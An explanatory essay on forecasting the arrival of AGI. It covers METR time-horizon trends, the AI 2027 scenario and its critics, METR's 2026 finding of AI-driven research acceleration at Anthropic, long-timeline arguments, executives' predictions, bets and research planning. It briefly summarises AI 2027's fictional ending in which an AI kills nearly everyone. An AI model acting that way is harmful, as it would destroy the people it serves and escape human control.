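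The faster trend has held so far. In May 2026 METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about fifteen minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 3.6 times in some fourteen months, or about once every four months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

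Whether this is good evidence about AGI depends on which tasks are measured. METR favours software because success is clear and an agent can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about twenty times longer than METR's on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Horizons on those two kinds of task differ by a factor of at least forty, or more than five doublings, so the choice of task can move an extrapolated date by nearly two years even on the fast trend.

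An 80% success rate is also low for unsupervised work, because an agent that has to get ten such tasks right in a row will succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Nobody knows how long a horizon is needed. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary to automate a company's programming from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

### *AI 2027* and its year

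Kokotajlo, Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company that automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one ending the company keeps racing and the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control. The numerical forecasts are in appendices. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story, since any specific guess is unlikely to be right.

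The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to the one most of its writers considered most likely (their mode). When they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The median is later than the mode because AI could easily arrive twenty years after 2027 but could hardly arrive two years before it. Writing a scenario widens the gap, because a writer who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will leave out most of the delays, each of which is individually unlikely.

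Much of the press missed the distinction. In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer, later estimates and reported that the forecasters had pushed back doomsday. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a more serious criticism after going through the timelines model and its code. One version of the model gave heavy weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years whether it starts at a minute or an hour. The forecast date therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on the data. titotal also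 found that this curve fitted the historical record poorly.

The forecasters had a reason to use a curve like this. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have no finite horizon, and growth in the horizon must speed up before AI reaches that level. But this doesn't show that growth is speeding up now, or that it speeds up by 10% with each doubling. The forecasters corrected the model, and in July Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He had never fully trusted the model, whose two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own was 2030.

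Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later during 2025, partly because of Lifland's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs, and partly because events were running behind the scenario. In early 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier. New models had stayed on the fast horizon trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Coding agents had also become a large business, with Anthropic's Claude Code earning $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

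### The November 2026 update

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reading internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

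Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute is growing no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms, which must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that labour must be ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

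In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. An SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo is thus back to about the date he gave in December 2022.

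They estimated the SAR date using several methods, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods start from the same company's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date comes from keeping only the old model's simulated futures that match the observed speed-up, which the model had given a very low probability.

Anthropic had the right to redact the underlying evidence, and it removed a majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The evidence still public is mainly an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending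 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR took no payment, which makes its reading easier to trust, but outsiders can't check the 80% figure because they can't see the redacted evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives faster growth in compute for experiments as another explanation for part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments, and a company would naturally give more of the latter to researchers who had become more productive. The estimates in the staff polls also look too high. If AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount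 to keep current models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3. That is probably too low as a total, because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but it is still far below ten.

Mowshowitz had expected acceleration and thought others were slow to notice it, but he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

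### The case for longer timelines

Even if METR's findings are all correct, they cover only AI research. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything.

One reason for doubt is that models lack skills every employee has. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the most important of these is continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job by doing it. He compared working with models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and then leave, while the teacher improves the written instructions for the next. No student, however clever, learns to play that way. A model that starts each task afresh has the same problem, and it won't show up on a benchmark made of separate tasks.

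Another reason is that much of what AI would need to learn lies outside software. An AI can test its own code in seconds, but finding out whether a negotiation, a drug or a factory layout worked takes longer, and the data may not exist until somebody collects it. Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, has long doubted that automated research alone can get around this. In a March 2025 essay, he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and that fully automating research requires so many different abilities that AI could by then automate much other work too.

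The third argument is about adoption, so it applies more to transformative AI than to AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. Hospitals, courts and banks may be as slow to benefit from AI, however capable it is. The economic data fit this argument so far. As Todd notes, most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

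Patel has since shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because AI has progressed quickly wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and he thinks much of AI research can be checked that way.

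He still thinks the missing skills matter. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. This is consistent with his shorter timelines if automated researchers can find a way to make AI learn on the job. Someone with longer timelines could doubt that they can, since research on learning from slow, messy feedback might itself need slow, messy feedback.

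According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Yet he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, so their views are much closer than their medians alone would suggest. Both agreed that the difference isn't huge and that a 20% chance is reason enough to have a plan.

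Larger groups were closer to Erdil in the spring. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

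The experts' median AGI date of 2050 excludes the 20% chance that there will be no agreement this century that AGI has arrived. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves the median to the late 2050s. The superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, unlike in the 2022 tournament. LEAP ran the poll six months before METR's assessment, so the results don't reflect any reaction to it.

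### What the recent scores can settle

The same panel's near-term forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Its experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos had nearly reached that before the poll closed. Todd's October 2026 scoring includes his own misses. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought wild, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

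The largest error was about mathematics. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in late 2024 gave a median date of around 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

An error of 28 years on one question does not by itself justify subtracting a couple of decades from the same people's AGI dates. The misses are not independent. Todd traces many of his to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so those forecasts failed together, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Most of the questions also concerned work with checkable answers, where both sides of the AGI dispute expect AI to be strong. Erdil's predictions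 for 2027 include robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Both could come true without changing his median date of 2040.

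## Why people ask for timelines, bet on them and plan by them

Few people would need a timeline if everyone could count on a clear warning that AGI was close, because they could get on with other things until then. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such warning will come.

The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because people in a group check how others are reacting while everyone is trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels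 foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that AI will give only ambiguous signs that AGI is near, never a clear alarm. People can explain away any achievement, as they did when chess turned out to need little general intelligence. Experts can't act as the alarm either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. At one conference, after a panel agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers, one of which was emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything.

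Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work on safety immediately. He thought the timing of inventions was rarely predictable more than a year or two ahead, so he wasn't asking for better forecasts. But if nobody will announce that the time has come, people have to judge it for themselves, and asking what others think is an obvious way to start.

One commenter, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that seeing no sign of AGI is at least weak evidence that it isn't close. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so it might be possible to pick a somewhat arbitrary milestone and train people to act on it. This would answer the argument if people could agree on a milestone, but so far they haven't. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as past candidates, and notes that AI has now managed them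 all without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. METR's findings of November 2026 may be the closest thing yet to an alarm, but forecasters who read them still disagreed about 2027.

One of the essay's predictions looks doubtful. Yudkowsky thought it might not become respectable to say that AGI was ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. It has been respectable for at least three years, so either AGI is very near or the social barrier to saying so was lower than he thought.

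### A forecast that directed money

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky published *The Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts arguing that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. In *AI Timelines*, he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His estimates were close to those from the AI Impacts survey and Cotra's biological anchors. A third method, which considered only how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested, gave lower figures of 8%, 13% and 20%.

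Open Philanthropy had produced many of the underlying studies to guide its own grants. The case for spending money depended on the 10% chance of something on this scale within fifteen years, which is enough to justify preparing for it, and not on the median, which was almost forty years away. Karnofsky admitted that no field of experts stood behind the estimate. He compared the situation to one in which greenhouse gas emissions had only just begun to rise and climate science didn't exist yet. It would be a mistake, he argued, to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions.

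He also had some sympathy for the suspicion that the whole discussion was a story clever people told themselves about their place in history. He answered that publishing the argument was the best way to find its flaws. Publishing works better for this if the critics are independent of the funder, and many people in the field are not. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer.

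### Why the forecasts resemble each other

Most of the evidence about how people use the question in conversation comes from community members' accounts on their own forums. They describe hearing it at parties in Berkeley and in conversations about careers. One post complains about a typical exchange, in which a newcomer asks an adviser whether a project makes sense "if my timelines are 10 years". The adviser expects AI in four years and thinks the project is worth doing only if there are more than six. She says yes because he asked about his timelines, and so she recommends a project she expects to fail. Others defended the adviser, arguing that if the two had to agree on a date first, they would never get to the advice.

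Several of these writers think a person's answer also signals whether they belong. One says that most people, if pressed, will admit that their number is a gut feeling or borrowed from someone else, and suspects that younger people in particular give a date partly for social reasons. Another says that timelines divide people, who have begun to argue about them as they do about politics.

If people do take their dates from one another, twenty similar forecasts are weaker evidence than twenty independent ones. Suppose the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5. Averaging twenty forecasts then reduces the error only as much as averaging about two independent forecasts would (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9), and adding another thousand people would hardly help.

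Lifland's record shows how one forecaster's timeline can come to depend on other people's. As the AI Futures Project documents, he described his early view by quoting Karnofsky's three probabilities, and he thinks that Cotra's revision and spending time with people who had shorter timelines later helped move his median earlier. Deferring to better-informed friends usually makes a person's forecast more accurate, but it is a mistake to count that forecast and the friends' forecasts as independent evidence.

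Selection adds to the problem, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to work on AI safety. The problem is also worse because many people in the field, Transformer reports, share offices, homes and funders, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Short timelines also discourage outside review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

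People with long timelines also tend to group together. Some members of the community regard Epoch AI and the people around it, including Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, as a separate scene with longer timelines and more optimism about safety. One critic recalled that people there reacted to a mention of short timelines with something more like disgust than curiosity. Barnett disputed this.

### What company leaders have predicted

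Most of the dates that reach the public come from people building the technology. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Elon Musk founded xAI.

| Who | When | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011, repeated in 2023 | Human-level AGI by about 2028, with a 50% chance | Open |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
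| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence possibly within "a few thousand days" | Open into the 2030s |
| Amodei | October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, possibly as early as 2026 | Open, since he allowed that it could take much longer |
| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, by one tracker's verdict |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed, by the same tracker's verdict |
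| Hassabis | July 2025 | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | Open |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person, perhaps by the end of 2026 and by 2027 at the latest | Weeks left on the first date |

Musk's dates have slipped the most plainly. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported his forecast for 2025. Late in 2025, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted that he had pushed the date back a year. His latest forecast, made at Davos and reported in ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* (2026), adds that AI will be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031.

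The tracker in the table is AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had graded five forecasts and marked only one correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and a grade of "missed" doesn't show how far off a forecast was. Coding agents were a large business by early 2026, so Altman wasn't far off, at least about programming.

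Critics often say that AI developers predict AGI soon to attract investors. Karnofsky made the point more mildly, comparing relying on AI developers for timelines to relying on solar or oil companies for climate forecasts. Some direct evidence of bias comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

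The record only partly supports this charge. Hassabis and Musk both profit from excitement about AI, yet their dates are years apart. Legg has kept roughly the same date since DeepMind was an obscure start-up, which is hard to explain by changing commercial needs. The superforecasters and academics in the earlier tournaments, most of whom had nothing to sell, underestimated progress. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a forecast against other evidence, but nobody can work out from the motive alone how many years to add.

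### Bets

A bet should show what someone believes more reliably than a stated opinion does. In the oldest well-known bet on AI timelines, *Bet 1* (2002), Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000 for the winner's chosen charity.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules for the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for 24 hours in all. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but this doesn't settle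 the bet because a computer has to pass under these rules. The bet remains open. In October 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question that Barnett (2020) posted gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Yudkowsky has a running bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether unaligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are left on the Earth's surface on that date (Caplan 2017).

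How likely must Yudkowsky think this is for the deal to be worth taking? Let *p* be the chance that the world ends this way in the thirteen years, and *r* the yearly return he can earn on money after inflation. He breaks even when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

If he can earn no interest, *p* is 50%, the figure people might expect from two-to-one odds. At 2% a year it falls to 35%, and at 4% to 17%. At about 5.5% it is zero, because $100 would double from interest alone. Caplan therefore called the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan.

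The bet therefore needn't reveal any disagreement. Two people who both think the world has a 30% chance of ending could make this bet and both expect to profit, if the one who gets the money now can earn 4% a year on it and the other can earn nothing. The lender also has to consider whether the borrower will be able to repay, or will remember to. The pessimist benefits only if he spends the money before the end rather than setting it aside for repayment. Yudkowsky has also said that this bet wasn't a firm statement of his beliefs. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

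Caplan has since made a second bet on the same terms, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 in 2030. A third, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, involves no loan. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the probability of his winning is one in six, and he can collect if the economy booms. But the bet is void if either man dies, so even this one pays nothing for predicting extinction.

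Bets on abilities are easier to settle, but both sides have to agree to them. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, challenged him again in 2024 over the 2025 date. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised that offer to $10 million. Musk accepted neither offer, and he would have lost the second bet.

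Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Gary Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage must be about 91% confident that AI will succeed to expect to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus comes out ahead at any lower probability, so his agreeing to the bet shows very little about what he believes, and the two added a note telling readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

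Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are writing prize-worthy books, writing prize-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so AI must manage at least one of these. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Long after that forecast, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which the judges might well accept as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

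### Whether the date should change the plan

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two safety projects, and neither is worth anything unless she finishes it before AI arrives. One takes three years and is worth 10 units. The other takes ten years and is worth 20. Her choice depends on which forecast of AI's arrival she believes.

| When AI arrives | Short timelines | Long timelines | Value of three-year project | Value of ten-year project |
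|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 40% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 40% | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| Later or never | 20% | 65% | 10 | 20 |

On short timelines, the three-year project has a higher expected value (60% of 10, or 6) than the ten-year project (20% of 20, or 4). On long timelines, the ten-year project is better, with an expected value of 13 compared with 9. The chance that AI arrives within three years doesn't affect the comparison, because neither project would be ready by then. With these values, the ten-year project is better whenever AI is more likely to arrive after ten years than between three and ten.

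A researcher with long timelines might still choose the faster project. Her contribution may count for more if AI comes early, before there is a larger field that could do much of the work without her. Suppose a success counts three times as much if AI arrives in three to ten years. On long timelines, the three-year project is then worth 10 × (3 × 25% + 65%) = 14, more than the slower project's 13. Many people who don't think early arrival is likely use this argument to justify planning for it. The argument fails if safety work is mostly hopeless when AI comes early, and nobody has a good way to measure how much more an early success would count.

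Planning by a forecast can also go wrong when everyone does it. If every funder ranks projects by the same forecast and pays only for the top few, the fast projects will have more money than they can use and the slow ones will have none, even if the forecast is correct. Funders can hedge by funding both kinds. One researcher can't divide ten years of work so easily, but a field can include people who plan for different dates.

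Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the AI safety community spends far too much effort on timelines. In her view, people have known for years that the danger is too great and too close, and a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. She has seen people give up good projects that would reach their peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse. She thinks they treat their median forecast as a deadline, as if their work would count only if they finished it by then.

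The example supports her on both points. With short timelines, the two projects would be equally good only if ten percentage points moved from the middle row to the last. Close to that point the choice hardly matters, because the projects are worth almost the same. Partial results matter more. If the ten-year project delivers 6 of its 20 units by the end of the third year, it is worth at least 40% × 6 + 20% × 20 = 6.4 on short timelines, slightly more than the three-year project.

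Elmore's critics answer that large changes do matter, and that people should plan around the whole distribution instead of fixating on the median. They add that careful forecasts have persuaded people in government to take AGI seriously. Elmore doubts this because she thinks forecasts make people panic and quibble over the date. Her example is a pause in AI development, which she would want whether AGI was two years away or twenty. But the date still affects how to campaign for a pause, because winning over a legislature can take several elections, and someone who expects AGI in 2027 doesn't have time for that.
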